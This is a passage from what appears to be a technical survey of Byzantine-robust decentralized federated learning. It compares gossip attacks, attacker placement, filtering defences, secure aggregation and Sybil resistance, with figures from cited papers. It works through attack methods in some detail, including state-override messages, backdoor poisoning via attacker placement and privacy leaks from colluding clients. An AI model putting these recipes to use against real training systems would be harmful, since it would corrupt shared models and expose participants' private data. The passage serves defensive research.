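Dissensus accounts for only the next exchange, and gossip quickly removes much of the disagreement it creates. Suppose each round halves the differences within each side of a network but removes only a tenth of the difference between the two sides. After ten rounds, 0.1% of the differences within each side remain, compared with 35% of the difference between the sides. An attacker who wants lasting disagreement should therefore push the two sides apart.

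Gaucher and colleagues' Spectral Heterogeneity attack does this by using the direction

aᵢ = eᵢ Σⱼ eⱼxⱼ

Here e is the eigenvector for μ2, the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph. It describes the pattern of differences that gossip takes longest to remove. Its entries are typically positive on one side of the network's weakest cut and negative on the other, so the attackers push the two sides in opposite directions.

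In the network of two groups of 13 honest nodes, all entries of e have the same size, and aᵢ is half the difference between the groups' averages. If the groups average 5 and −5, the attackers push every node in the first group up and every node in the second down.

CS+ withstood this attack in Gaucher and colleagues' digit tests on the same network. The attack disrupted trimming, ClippedGossip and IOS more than Dissensus or *A Little Is Enough* did. In their tests on CIFAR-10, changes in training loss under the two network attacks did not always affect accuracy on new images.

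### Overriding or isolating a node

An attacker who knows a neighbour's inputs can also choose that neighbour's next model. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023) introduced the state-override attack, in which the attacker subtracts the honest models' contribution from its target and divides the result by the weight the neighbour gives the attacker's model. Suppose the node in the example gives a weight of 1/5 to each model, including its own. The honest models contribute 0.8, so to move the node to 10, the attacker sends (10 − 0.8)/(1/5) = 46. The attacker computes a different message for each neighbour, so that every neighbour ends up at 10.

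The sandtrap attack isolates one node. The attacker sends the victim −4, as in Dissensus, so the victim learns only from its own data. It sends its other neighbours an average of the honest models, excluding the victim's, so their training can continue.

Both attacks work immediately against plain averaging. Raynal and colleagues also tested them against ClippedGossip, which they call by its earlier name, self-centred clipping. Eight honest nodes and one attacker trained on handwritten digits, with different classes at different nodes. The nodes were connected either in a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap around or in a dumbbell with two groups of four honest nodes. Calculating the theoretical clipping radius requires knowing which nodes are honest, so they also tried a fixed radius of 1.

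| Network | Accuracy of | Theoretical radius | Fixed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Honest nodes, no attack | 83.9% | 87.0% |
| Grid | Honest nodes, state override | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Grid | Isolated node, sandtrap | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Grid | Other honest nodes, sandtrap | 62.1% | 49.4% |
| Dumbbell | Honest nodes, no attack | 62.6% | 80.8% |
| Dumbbell | Honest nodes, state override | 9.8% | 9.8% |
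| Dumbbell | Isolated node, sandtrap | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| Dumbbell | Other honest nodes, sandtrap | 43.3% | 35.3% |

In the override test, the attacker's target was a model with all parameters set to zero, whose predictions are no better than guessing. Every honest node's model reached this target within 150 of the 300 epochs. The attack was faster with the theoretical radius, which depends on the distances between honest models. When the attacker pushed its neighbours' models away from those of the other nodes, the neighbours' radius grew, so the attacker could push them further. Early in training, the radius was up to 1,000 times as large as without an attack.

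### Choosing which nodes to compromise

The attackers' positions matter in the theorems too, since both b and μ2 depend on which nodes are Byzantine. Gaucher and colleagues point out that the same network can meet their condition if the attackers are well spread and fail it if someone places them deliberately.

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, looked for the most damaging positions. Their score measures how much weight the Byzantine nodes' messages carry at the average honest node, added up over T rounds of plain gossip:

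Φ = (1/h) Σ_{t=1..T} Σ_{i honest} Σ_{k Byzantine} (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ

W is the matrix of mixing weights, h is the number of honest nodes, and (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ is the weight that a value from node k has at node i after t rounds. Suppose three nodes form a line and use Metropolis weights. Over two rounds, an attacker in the middle scores 0.67 and an attacker at one end scores 0.39. The attacker at the end scores lower because its messages take longer to reach the other end.

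There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five nodes out of 50. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore add one node at a time, always the one that raises the score most, and then try swapping nodes. The search requires no training runs, but it requires knowing the whole network.

The experiments used six networks of 50 nodes each, in which nodes had four to five neighbours on average. Five nodes were malicious, and the honest nodes used plain gossip for 30 rounds on evenly distributed digit data. In one attack, the malicious nodes added the same large shift to their models. In the other, they planted a backdoor by stamping a white square on a fifth of their training images and labelling these images 0. The table compares placing the malicious nodes at random positions, at the nodes with the most neighbours, and at the nodes chosen by score with swapping.

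| Network | Accuracy lost, in points: random / most neighbours / score | Backdoor success: random / most neighbours / score |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten cliques | 18.2 / 18.4 / 21.2 | 39% / 37% / 44% |
| Ten more closely linked cliques | 19.8 / 19.9 / 20.8 | 41% / 39% / 45% |
| A few hubs with many links | 14.1 / 19.6 / 20.5 | 20% / 50% / 60% |
| Five communities | 16.1 / 20.6 / 21.3 | 27% / 56% / 65% |
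| Dense core, sparse edge | 13.1 / 19.3 / 20.8 | 17% / 50% / 61% |
| Links between nearby nodes | 15.2 / 15.3 / 20.6 | 32% / 29% / 49% |

The attackers' position made little difference in the two networks of cliques, where most nodes are in similar positions. In the network with a dense core, placing attackers carefully more than tripled the backdoor's success. Choosing the nodes with the most neighbours worked well on networks with hubs or a core, but no better than choosing at random where links joined nearby nodes. MaxSpAN-FL, an earlier strategy that keeps attackers far apart, did slightly better than the score on the closely linked cliques (46% backdoor success) but reached only 32% on the network with a core.

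Many evaluations place attackers at random or in fixed positions. These results suggest that such tests can make a defence look safer than it is.

### Judging neighbours by one's own model

A median does not protect a node whose neighbours are mostly malicious. MoNNA and ClippedGossip instead measure distances from the node's own model, and other methods use that model to decide which neighbours to reject.

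In UBAR, a method from 2021, a node that has d neighbours and expects f of them to be malicious first keeps the d − f models closest to its own. It then averages only those with a lower loss than its own model on its local data.

BALANCE, which Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, does not need an estimate of the number of attackers. In round t of T, node i accepts neighbour j's model if

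‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ c · e^(−kt/T) · ‖xᵢ‖

The node averages the accepted models and combines the result with its own model, giving each half the weight by default. With the default settings of c = 0.3 and k = 1, the node accepts models within a distance of 30% of its own model's length at the start of training and 11% at the end. This tolerance shrinks because honest models should move closer together during training.

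Fang and colleagues tested the method with 20 nodes, four of them malicious. Each node had ten neighbours, and 80% of its handwritten digits came from one class. The table shows the highest error rate among the honest nodes' models.

| Rule | No attack | Altered features | Attack on trimmed mean | Attack on BALANCE | Dissensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 90% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 49% | 81% | 87% | 86% |
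| Median | 14% | 45% | 63% | 66% | 87% |
| ClippedGossip | 10% | 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| UBAR | 14% | 90% | 14% | 14% | 23% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 10% |

UBAR withstood most of these attacks but failed when malicious nodes trained on altered features, even when only two of the 20 nodes did so. BALANCE was the only method that withstood attacks from half of the nodes. It also withstood the attack designed against it, in which malicious nodes make small changes to honest models, when 80% of the nodes were malicious.

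### What BALANCE guarantees

The theorem for BALANCE is much weaker than these results. It assumes that all honest nodes draw on the same data distribution and that the honest subgraph is connected. For general losses, it limits the average squared gradient over T rounds to

2(F₀ − F*)/(ηT) + 4Lησ² + 4cρψ(1 − a)/η

The first term is the error that further training removes, and the second comes from gradient noise. F₀ and F* are the starting loss and the loss at the point that training approaches, η is the learning rate, and L is an upper limit on how quickly gradients change. In the last term, a is the weight a node gives its own model, while ρ and ψ are upper limits on the lengths of gradients and models, respectively.

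The last term disappears if a = 1, when nodes ignore their neighbours. The proof treats every accepted model, honest or malicious, as a disturbance of limited size. It therefore requires no honest majority in any neighbourhood, but it does not show that cooperation helps. The assumptions already limit the squared gradient to ρ², but the last term is at least 16ρ² at the largest value of the tolerance c that the theorem permits, so the guarantee is useful only when c is much smaller.

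A malicious neighbour that knows a node's model can also send a model just within the node's tolerance. If all the models the node accepts lie at the edge of that tolerance in the same direction, one exchange with the default settings can move the node's model by 15% of its length at the start of training and by 5.5% at the end.

Gabrielli and Tolomei found that BALANCE is also sensitive to where the malicious nodes are in the network. They took two 20-node networks from BALANCE's original evaluation, each with four malicious nodes, and changed only which nodes were malicious. The backdoor's success rate rose from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring.

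However, they let the tolerance fall from 150% to 91% of a model's length, instead of from 30% to 11%. With their setting, a node would accept a model whose parameters are all zero for the first 81% of training. The experiment shows how much placement matters when the tolerance is loose, but not that BALANCE fails with its default tolerance. Unless the attackers on the ring are all next to one another, they also split the honest nodes into disconnected groups, a case the theorem excludes.

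### Neighbourhoods with a malicious majority

Sun, Liu and colleagues, in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, designed DFL-Dual for nodes that have mostly malicious neighbours and very different data. It compares the neighbours' data as well as their models:

1. The node creates an artificial dataset for each neighbour. It starts from random images and adjusts them until they would produce roughly the same change in the model as the neighbour's training did.
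2. It measures the distances between these datasets and adds the distances between the models.
3. For each neighbour, it uses these distances to split the other nodes into two groups. It picks the group whose models point in the direction most similar to its own model, and gives the neighbour a score based on its distance from that group.
4. It splits all the nodes into two groups by score and averages the group that is more similar to its own model.

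Sun and colleagues report that the artificial images reveal almost nothing about the real ones. The method has to reconstruct a dataset for every neighbour in every round, which takes much more computation than calculating a single distance, as BALANCE does.

In the default test, six of ten nodes were malicious. On CIFAR-10, DFL-Dual reached 49.1% accuracy when the malicious nodes flipped labels, close to the 50.0% that plain averaging reached without attackers. The next-best method, BRIDGE with a median, reached 34.9%. DFL-Dual also kept backdoor success low when eight of the ten nodes were malicious and the two honest ones were neighbours.

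Both kinds of comparison were necessary. In one test on digits, removing the data comparison raised a backdoor's success rate from 0.6% to 95.8%. In another, choosing groups without checking their similarity to the node's own model raised the rate from 0.5% to 95.2%.

Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and imitated the average honest model. Malicious peers can go further and send each target a close imitation of the target's own model, which both choices of group use as their reference. The paper gives no theorem that limits the damage from such an attack.

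*Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues, 2024) presents WFAgg, which runs the received models through several filters with different criteria, so that one filter may catch what another misses. WFAgg performed better than Multi-Krum and a clustering method, but only in tests with similar data at all nodes.

| Method | Similarity of honest data | Neighbourhoods with a malicious majority |
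|---|---|---|
| UBAR | Honest neighbours' models must do well on the node's own data | Possible in principle if the node knows how many neighbours are malicious, but no guarantee |
| BALANCE | Same distribution in the theorem, uneven data in tests | Covered by the theorem if the honest subgraph is connected; tested with up to 80% of all nodes malicious |
| DFL-Dual | Designed for very uneven data | Designed for this case and tested with up to 80% of all nodes malicious, but no theorem |
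| WFAgg | Same distribution in tests | Assumes an honest majority overall; the share in each neighbourhood may vary |

### The cost to honest minorities

Rules that reject unusual models can leave some honest nodes with inaccurate models even when nobody attacks. Fang and colleagues tested this by giving each node images of only three of the ten digits. Without attackers, the worst node's error was 10% with plain averaging, 17% with the trimmed mean, 42% with UBAR, 46% with Krum and 56% with the median. They report the worst node's error because a low average can hide a few very inaccurate models.

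BALANCE matched plain averaging's 10% error without an attack, and its error rose to at most 14% under attack. But its tolerance must suit the most unusual honest node as well as the typical one. When Fang and colleagues made the tolerance shrink too quickly, nodes rejected honest neighbours and their errors rose. A node that rejects every neighbour trains alone, and training alone gave a 29% error in the main digit test, almost three times the error with cooperation. A wider tolerance would let such a node accept its neighbours' models, but it would also let in more malicious ones.

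Small groups are also vulnerable when an attack isolates the node that links them to the rest of the network. In the dumbbell network that Raynal and colleagues tested, a single link joined two groups, and the isolated node was at one end of it. With the theoretical radius, the three other nodes on its side fell to 35.8% accuracy, while the four on the far side kept 48.8%. With a fixed radius, the figures were 24.7% and 45.2%. The smaller group had fewer partners to learn from and still received poor models from the isolated node.

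### Noisy channels

Radio links add random errors to models, and these errors build up as nodes pass models on. Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *FedSharp*, using a ring where nodes take turns to train and send their models to several nodes ahead of them. Near an optimum, the noise in each parameter settles at a variance of about

σ²/(2qηh)

Here σ² is the noise variance of one transmission, q is the number of received models that a node averages, η is the learning rate, and h is the curvature of the loss. Noise grows as the learning rate falls, because smaller training steps correct less of each new error.

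In the experiments, the noise in each transmission had a standard deviation σ of 0.01, and the learning rate fell to about 0.0019 after 500 rounds. If h is 1 and a node uses only one received model, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16, or 16 times σ. Averaging 33 models reduces it to about 0.03.

Noise can also help attackers. The average of the honest models contains less noise than any one of them, so it tends to have a lower loss. An attacker can send this average with a large change to one parameter, which hardly affects the loss. A rule that selects the model with the lowest loss may then choose the attacker's model over an honest one. UBAR's second test also relies on loss, so it could have the same problem.

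In FedSharp, each node compares the models it receives with their coordinate-wise median. The node rejects a model if its largest deviation in any parameter is too large compared with its typical deviation. It then averages the models with the lowest loss and trains its model to be less sensitive to noise and to stay close to that average.

The digit model had roughly 90,000 parameters, and its limit on this ratio was 11.9. Changing a single parameter can produce a ratio of up to 300, which is well over the limit. But an attacker who spread an equal change over about 630 parameters would stay within it, and only the loss test could then stop the attack.

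Sinha and colleagues tested the method with 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine. Its accuracy on digits was 93.5% to 94.9%, compared with 29.4% to 38.1% for Basil, an earlier method that selects a single model. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 32.8% to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% to 30.5% for Basil. Under one attack, Basil's accuracy collapsed even though it rejected every malicious model, so noise must have caused the collapse.

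The comparison also favoured FedSharp because each node received 66 models instead of ten and took five training steps per turn instead of one. A ring in which every node receives models from two thirds of the others is also dense. The attackers' positions were random, so an honest node received 22 malicious models on average, whereas the worst arrangement would give it 33 out of 66.

### The case against removing the server

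Raynal and colleagues argue that peer-to-peer training is always less robust than training with a server. In a network of 100 nodes with ten neighbours each, a node averages 11 models, its own and its neighbours', so a malicious peer supplies one of 11. With a server, a malicious client supplies only one of the 100 updates averaged. A malicious peer can also target a single victim, send different models to different neighbours and observe each neighbour's model. If nodes may choose their neighbours, it can connect to every node and observe all their models.

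An honest server receives every update and could run any robust aggregation rule that peers use, so removing the server cannot improve protection against malicious clients.

To isolate the effect of equivocation, Raynal and colleagues compared training through a server with training among nine fully connected peers, one of them malicious. The attacker sent each peer a noisy copy of that peer's own model, or sent the server a noisy copy of the average of the honest models. With plain averaging, the peers' models were less accurate than the server's. With the geometric median or ClippedGossip, the two designs were almost equally accurate, but peers connected in a ring still failed. Most of the peers' disadvantage under this weak attack therefore came from having few neighbours.

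The positive theorems for gossip do not contradict the argument, because Raynal and colleagues compare peers with an honest server, while the theorems concern how many malicious nodes a network can withstand when no machine is trusted. Gaucher and colleagues assume attackers with the same powers that Raynal and colleagues describe. These attackers know everything, work together and send different models to different neighbours. The theorems still guarantee progress if the honest nodes are well enough connected.

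The networks in the successful attacks on ClippedGossip were too weakly connected for its guarantee to apply, according to Gaucher and colleagues' analysis. When honest nodes have up to one Byzantine neighbour (b = 1), the analysis requires the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph, μ2, to be above 8 for this method. Even eight fully connected honest nodes only reach 8. In the grid, where b = 1, removing the attacker leaves an honest subgraph with μ2 = 2. No algorithm has a general guarantee there, because that would require 2b to be below μ2, and the two are equal. In the dumbbell, μ2 is at most 0.5. Raynal and colleagues nevertheless state that their set-up met all of ClippedGossip's assumptions.

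Raynal and colleagues' conclusion may also not apply to every way of training without a server. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* that training with a server and training without one differ mainly in the training protocol, not the shape of the network. Nodes can train separately and then average their models, as in gossip, or solve one optimisation problem jointly. Li and colleagues expect this choice to affect robustness, but they describe the joint approach as under-explored.

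Fully connected peers can also remove the disadvantage by using signatures and a time limit to agree on everyone's updates before combining them. Each update then has the same influence as it would with an honest server, but the peers still see one another's individual updates.

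## Hiding updates from aggregators while still filtering them

Whoever runs a robust aggregation rule normally has to read each client's update, which can reveal the client's private data. Secure aggregation protects privacy by revealing only the combined update, but this also hides the individual updates that the rule compares to find attackers.

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) explains the usual version, in which each pair of clients agrees on a random vector. One client adds the vector to its update and the other subtracts it, so the vectors cancel when the server sums the updates. If five clients hide 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 in this way, the server learns that the total is 104, but not that one client sent 100.

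### Calculating with secret shares

Two servers can compare updates without seeing them if each client uses secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces. Suppose all calculations wrap around at 100, so 99 + 1 = 0 and 98 stands for −2. To send 9, client A sends a random number, 62, to server 1 and 47 to server 2, because 62 + 47 = 109, which wraps around to 9. Client B splits 11 the same way.

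| | A's update | B's update | Sum | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 62 | 35 | 97 | 27 |
| Server 2 | 47 | 76 | 23 | 71 |
| Both together | 9 | 11 | 20 | −2 |

Each server can add and subtract its own shares without help. Neither can square the difference alone, so they use a random number r and hold both r and its square in shares. Suppose numbers wrap around at 100 and r is 13, split into 50 and 63. Its square, 169, wraps around to 69, which is split into 20 and 49.

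Each server subtracts its share of r from its share of the difference and publishes the result. The results, 77 and 8, add up to e = 85, which stands for −2 − 13. Publishing e reveals nothing about −2 because each server has only a share of r. The square of the difference is (e + r)² = e² + 2er + r², and each server can compute a share of it. Server 1 gets 45 and server 2 gets 59, which add up to 4 modulo 100, the square of −2.

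Repeating this for every parameter and adding the results gives the squared distance between two updates. The same method gives the squared length of a single update.

### Running Krum on hidden updates

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, use two servers to run rules that depend only on distances, such as Krum:

1. Each client splits its update into two shares and sends one to each server.
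2. The servers compute the distance between every pair of updates, but only the filtering server learns the results.
3. The filtering server applies the rule and gives each client a weight, such as 1 if it accepts the update and 0 if it doesn't. It splits these weights into shares too.
4. The servers multiply the weights by the updates, still in shares. The model server learns only the total and uses it to change the public model.

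The protocol gives the same result as applying the rule directly to the updates, so it tolerates as many Byzantine clients as the rule does. Each client uploads about twice as much data as it would without the protocol. He et al. found the overhead moderate in a simulation with five clients and 1.2 million parameters, but with 1,000 clients the servers would have to compute 499,500 pairwise distances.

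He et al. consider the leaked distances harmless for large networks. But a filtering server that colludes with clients can use the distances to learn about an honest client's update. Suppose one colluding client sends only zeros and another sends a 1 for the first parameter and zeros for the rest. Their squared distances from an honest update x are ‖x‖² and ‖x‖² − 2x₁ + 1, which together reveal x₁. One parameter among millions means little, but the colluding clients could instead send a vector that tests whether a particular patient's record influenced the update.

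The combined update can also reveal an individual client's update. Krum outputs a single client's update, and the filtering server knows whose it is. Multi-Krum avoids this by averaging several accepted updates.

Like DP2Guard, this scheme assumes that the servers follow the protocol, though they may try to infer private information from the data they receive. A filtering server that broke the protocol could give one client a weight of 1 and all others 0, then read that client's update from the change in the public model. The model server would not detect this because it receives only shares of the weights.

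### ELSA and servers that cheat

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) protects privacy even if one of the two servers is malicious. The servers check each update individually and reject it if it is too long. Clients secret-share the binary digits of their parameters, and the number of digits limits the size of each parameter. The servers convert these digits into shares they can add, compute the squared length, and learn only whether it exceeds a public limit.

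A malicious server could try to learn about a client's update by altering the messages it sends to the other server. For example, it could introduce an error that changes the final total only if a hidden digit is 1. To prevent this, ELSA has each client supply the random numbers that the servers need to process its update, so the client can work out which messages they should exchange. The client sends both servers a hash of these messages. If the honest server sees messages that don't match the hash, it stops processing that update before the checks reveal anything.

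The hash does not cover the final addition. An error there changes the total by the same amount whatever the honest updates are, so it reveals nothing about those updates but does corrupt the model. Rathee and colleagues therefore guarantee privacy against a malicious server but not a correct result. The malicious server can also get honest clients excluded, so the honest server refuses to reveal a total that contains too few updates.

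Protection against a malicious server added 7% to 25% to the running time. One test used 100 clients and 500,000 parameters, with only the limit on each parameter applied. The client's part took 23 seconds and the servers' part took 17. Each client sent 258 megabytes for an update of only two megabytes. Clients with slow connections can send less if the servers generate the random numbers themselves.

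A limit on length is also a weak filter. With a limit of 2, the servers reject the update of 100 in the example, but an attacker can send −2 instead and lower the average from 1.0 to 0.4. The attacker could do almost the same damage if every honest update were exactly 1, a case in which an (f, κ)-robust rule would have to return 1. *ScionFL* (2022) points out that ELSA cannot run the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, and considers ELSA too weak against Min-Max, an attack that keeps malicious updates within the spread of the honest ones.

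### DSFL and colluding clients

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to filter updates without computationally heavy cryptography. It starts from a flaw in LSFL, an earlier two-server system in which each client adds random noise to one copy of its model and subtracts the same noise from the other. One server sends the other the difference between half of each client's share and the average model. If one client reveals its own share to the receiving server, that server can work out the average and then every other client's model.

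DSFL keeps the noisy copies but compares groups. A grouping server assigns clients to overlapping groups and sends the group lists to a model server, along with the sum of its shares for each group. The model server adds its own shares to obtain each group's average and measures how far that average is from the overall average. A client's score is the sum of these distances for all its groups, so a client in four groups tends to have a higher score than one in two, even if both are honest. The grouping server keeps the clients whose scores are closest to the median, and clients it repeatedly rejects eventually must leave.

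Herath and colleagues argue that the model server cannot recover individual models because there are fewer groups than clients. However, a single colluding client can be enough to expose another client's model. In their example with ten clients, one group contains clients 1, 6 and 8, and another contains clients 1, 6 and 9. Subtracting one group's total from the other's gives the difference between the models of clients 8 and 9. If client 9 shares its model with the model server, the server can compute client 8's.

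DSFL's filter worked well against attackers who flipped labels and reversed their updates. On unevenly split CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, DSFL reached 61.2% accuracy with 20% of clients malicious, compared with 59.6% for LSFL and 56.9% for ELSA. But on evenly split data, DSFL reached 68.9% with 10% of clients malicious, while plain averaging reached 55.2% without attackers. Filtering alone is unlikely to explain this gap, so the training conditions may have differed.

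| Design | What a server learns besides the combined update | If one server falsifies its work |
|---|---|---|
| He, Karimireddy and Jaggi | All pairwise distances | Assumed not to happen |
| ELSA | Which updates pass the length test | Privacy holds, but the model may be wrong |
| DSFL | Group averages and distances | Assumed not to happen |

### Non-collusion and honest majorities

In all three designs, the servers can read every update if they combine their shares. Herath and colleagues present DSFL as removing LSFL's assumption that servers do not collude, but their security theorems still rely on it.

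Replicated servers with an honest majority keep the model correct, but every replica reads every update, so one curious replica can breach privacy. If updates are split into shares instead, one honest server is enough to protect privacy, however many servers there are, but one malicious server can corrupt the model. Clients can find a false answer by comparing the replicas' answers, but servers can secretly exchange shares without leaving evidence.

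The non-collusion assumption therefore depends on how separate the servers' operators are. Rathee and colleagues leave this separation to the application's developer and point to existing systems that divide trust this way, including one for Firefox usage statistics. *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* argues that non-colluding servers may be unrealistic in most applications.

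### One server and many shareholders

So and colleagues' system, BREA, needs only one server because clients hold shares of one another's updates. It uses Shamir's secret sharing, in which the secret is a polynomial's value at 0 and each recipient gets the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. For example, a client can hide 9 in the line 9 + 4x and send out 13, 17 and 21, the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3. One of these numbers alone reveals nothing about the secret, but any two determine the line and therefore the 9. A polynomial of degree T keeps the secret safe from up to T colluding recipients.

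Clients compute distances on the shares and send the results to the server, which reconstructs the distances and selects updates as Multi-Krum does. The clients then add their shares of the selected updates, and the server reconstructs the total. The server learns all the distances, as the filtering server does in the two-server protocol, and clients have to trust its selection.

If A of the N clients are Byzantine, D drop out and T collude to read updates, BREA requires

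N ≥ 2A + D + 2T + 1

Computing a squared distance doubles the polynomial's degree to 2T, so the server needs 2T + 1 correct values to reconstruct it. The server needs two more values for each false value it corrects. A separate condition limits how many updates it can select.

In tests by So and colleagues with 40 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, BREA converged about as fast as plain federated averaging. But with these numbers, BREA can keep updates private from at most seven colluding clients (T ≤ 7). The 12 attackers could not ruin the model, but they could pool their shares and read the honest clients' updates. To protect both the model and privacy from the same A attackers, BREA needs N ≥ 4A + 1 clients, which allows nine attackers among 40.

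Each client sends a share to every other client, so 40 clients exchange 1,560 shares per round. The convergence theorem assumes that all clients draw data from the same distribution.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, is another way to use only one server. *SABLE* (Choffrut, Sirdey and Guerraoui, 2023) uses it to compute the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which cannot be computed from the distances between updates alone.

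### What neighbours can learn

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, found that peer-to-peer training was less private than training with a server, although its advocates often present it as more private because no server collects the updates. A peer that followed the protocol could tell more accurately whether a neighbour had trained on a particular image than a client could when training with a server. It could also reconstruct other peers' training images. A malicious peer could strengthen such attacks by influencing its neighbours' models.

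A neighbour's model reveals so much partly because it depends mostly on data from nearby peers. In a chain of five peers, the last peer's update has only 1/54 of its original weight when it reaches the first. With a server, every client's update counts equally in the model that everyone receives.

Because peers receive one another's individual models, an attacker can also work out a neighbour's gradient. Suppose the attacker knows that a victim has just averaged models with values 0, 1 and 2 to get 1. If the victim next sends 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, its gradient must be (1 − 0.8) / 0.1 = 2. The attacker can then look for training examples that would produce this gradient.

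Adding neighbours makes each model depend less on any one peer's data, but it also lets an attacker see more models. Secure aggregation can hide individual models, but the average of a small neighbourhood still reveals a lot. Pasquini and colleagues therefore conclude that, with the protections available at the time, private peer-to-peer training required a fully connected network, which removes the practical advantage of peer-to-peer training.

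### Giskard finds a median by counting

Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, accept that peers' models need protection but avoid having every peer communicate with every other. Their protocol finds the coordinate-wise median by asking how many peers have a value at or below a given number, called the pivot. Each peer compares the values itself, so the network only has to add up ones and zeros:

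1. Before training, peers agree on a random number that assigns them to small committees arranged in a tree.
2. The root committee announces a pivot for each parameter. Each peer answers 1 if its value is at or below the pivot and 0 otherwise.
3. Each peer splits its answers into Shamir shares for the members of a committee at the bottom of the tree. The committee checks that each answer b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1, without learning b. It counts invalid answers as 0.
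4. Committees add up the answers and pass the totals up the tree, still in shares.
5. The root committee adds random noise, reveals the noisy count and keeps the half of the range that should contain the median. Its midpoint becomes the next pivot.

Suppose four honest peers hold 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, one peer is Byzantine, no noise is added, and the search starts between −2 and 2. At a pivot of 0, at most one peer answers 1, so the median must be higher. At a pivot of 1, at least three of the five answer 1, so the median must be 1 or lower. After four more questions, the range is 0.9375 to 1, and the Byzantine peer could not have changed the outcome of any step.

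Because committees only add up answers, the tree does not lower the threshold as a hierarchy of medians would. Without noise, the search itself tolerates any Byzantine minority, and Touat and colleagues prove that the result for each parameter is within

√((n − f)/(⌈n/2⌉ − f)) · σ + q/2

of the honest average, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values and q is the width of the final range. With 24 Byzantine peers among 100, the factor before σ is 1.71.

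Giskard requires fewer than a quarter of all peers to be Byzantine. The same limit applies to each committee, because checking an answer involves multiplying shares, which doubles the polynomial's degree, as in BREA. Giskard also assumes that the attacker chooses which peers to corrupt before the committees form. It reuses the same tree throughout training, so an attacker who could corrupt peers later would need to corrupt only part of the root committee.

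### What Giskard costs

Touat and colleagues used a formula, instead of running a network of that size, to calculate how much data the busiest peer would send and receive with up to one million peers. With one million peers, finding the median of a single parameter with ten questions would require that peer to transfer 146 gigabytes if 5% of peers are Byzantine, 2 terabytes if 10% are, and 3.1 petabytes if 20% are.

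The amount of data rises so steeply because larger committees are needed to keep malicious members below a quarter. By a rough calculation, a committee needs a few hundred members when 10% of peers are Byzantine and several thousand when 20% are. If one committee served the whole network, its members would have to handle even more data, 45 terabytes when 5% of peers are Byzantine and 44 petabytes when 20% are.

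The amount of data each peer handles also grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If 10% of peers are Byzantine, the busiest peer would have to handle about 2 petabytes per training round for a model with only 1,000 parameters. Generating the noise accounts for almost 90% of this.

The noise added to the counts provides differential privacy, which limits how much the published counts can reveal about any one peer's data. This limit has to hold across every question asked during training, so the noise has variance TdN/(2ρ), where T is the number of rounds, d the number of parameters, N the number of questions per parameter and ρ the permitted leakage. With 100 rounds, a million parameters, ten questions and ρ = 1, the standard deviation is about 22,000 peers, so the counts would be useful only in a network much larger than that.

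Adding noise after counting harms accuracy less than having each peer add noise to its own update, which makes honest updates differ more from one another and lets malicious ones deviate further without standing out. In a test with 11,850 peers, 24% of them Byzantine, and images of handwritten characters, Giskard's method reached 63.1% accuracy under the attack from *Fall of Empires*. Adding noise to each update gave 10% with the median and 16.0% with CAF, a more robust rule. These results used a weak privacy setting (ε = 100).

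Uneven data remain a problem. In tests without noise, where 25 of 100 peers were Byzantine, Giskard's median reached 93% accuracy on moderately uneven digit data under the same attack but only 18% on very uneven data. On the very uneven data, the trimmed mean reached 47% and CAF 97%. CAF handles uneven data best, but it is one of the hardest rules to hide because it needs repeated calculations that are impractical on secret shares. None of these accuracy tests included the cryptography.

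### ROBY's shared dataset

*ROBY* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) filters models without a server. Peers maintain a shared dataset, which they update during training and use as a common benchmark when applying robust aggregation rules, helping them agree on which models to reject. A separate two-layer method hides their local models, and Tang and colleagues report that it doesn't reduce accuracy or add computation or communication. In their tests, ROBY was more robust and more private than methods that use a server.

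Giskard limits each Byzantine peer to one false answer per question, regardless of what data the honest peers hold, while ROBY's filtering depends on how well the shared dataset represents every honest peer's data.

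## Identity and verification in open networks

An attacker who joins Giskard's network as 1,000 peers can give 1,000 false answers to every question. The thresholds for replicas, hierarchies and gossip networks have the same weakness because they are based on the number of identities or the weight of their links, not on the number of people behind them. Under the one-third limit for fully connected peers, ten honest peers can tolerate four Byzantine ones. If joining is free, one attacker can register five identities, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the gossip network with two groups of 13 honest nodes, CS+ can withstand three Byzantine neighbours per honest node, so an attacker can exceed the limit by linking four identities to the same node.

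Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the published papers either suggested certification by a trusted authority or offered no solution. Certification works only if the authority gives each participant exactly one identity, and according to the survey, Douceur gives no method for ensuring this.

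### Making identities costly

A trusted server can simply refuse unknown participants. An open network has to base influence on something that an attacker can't create for free:

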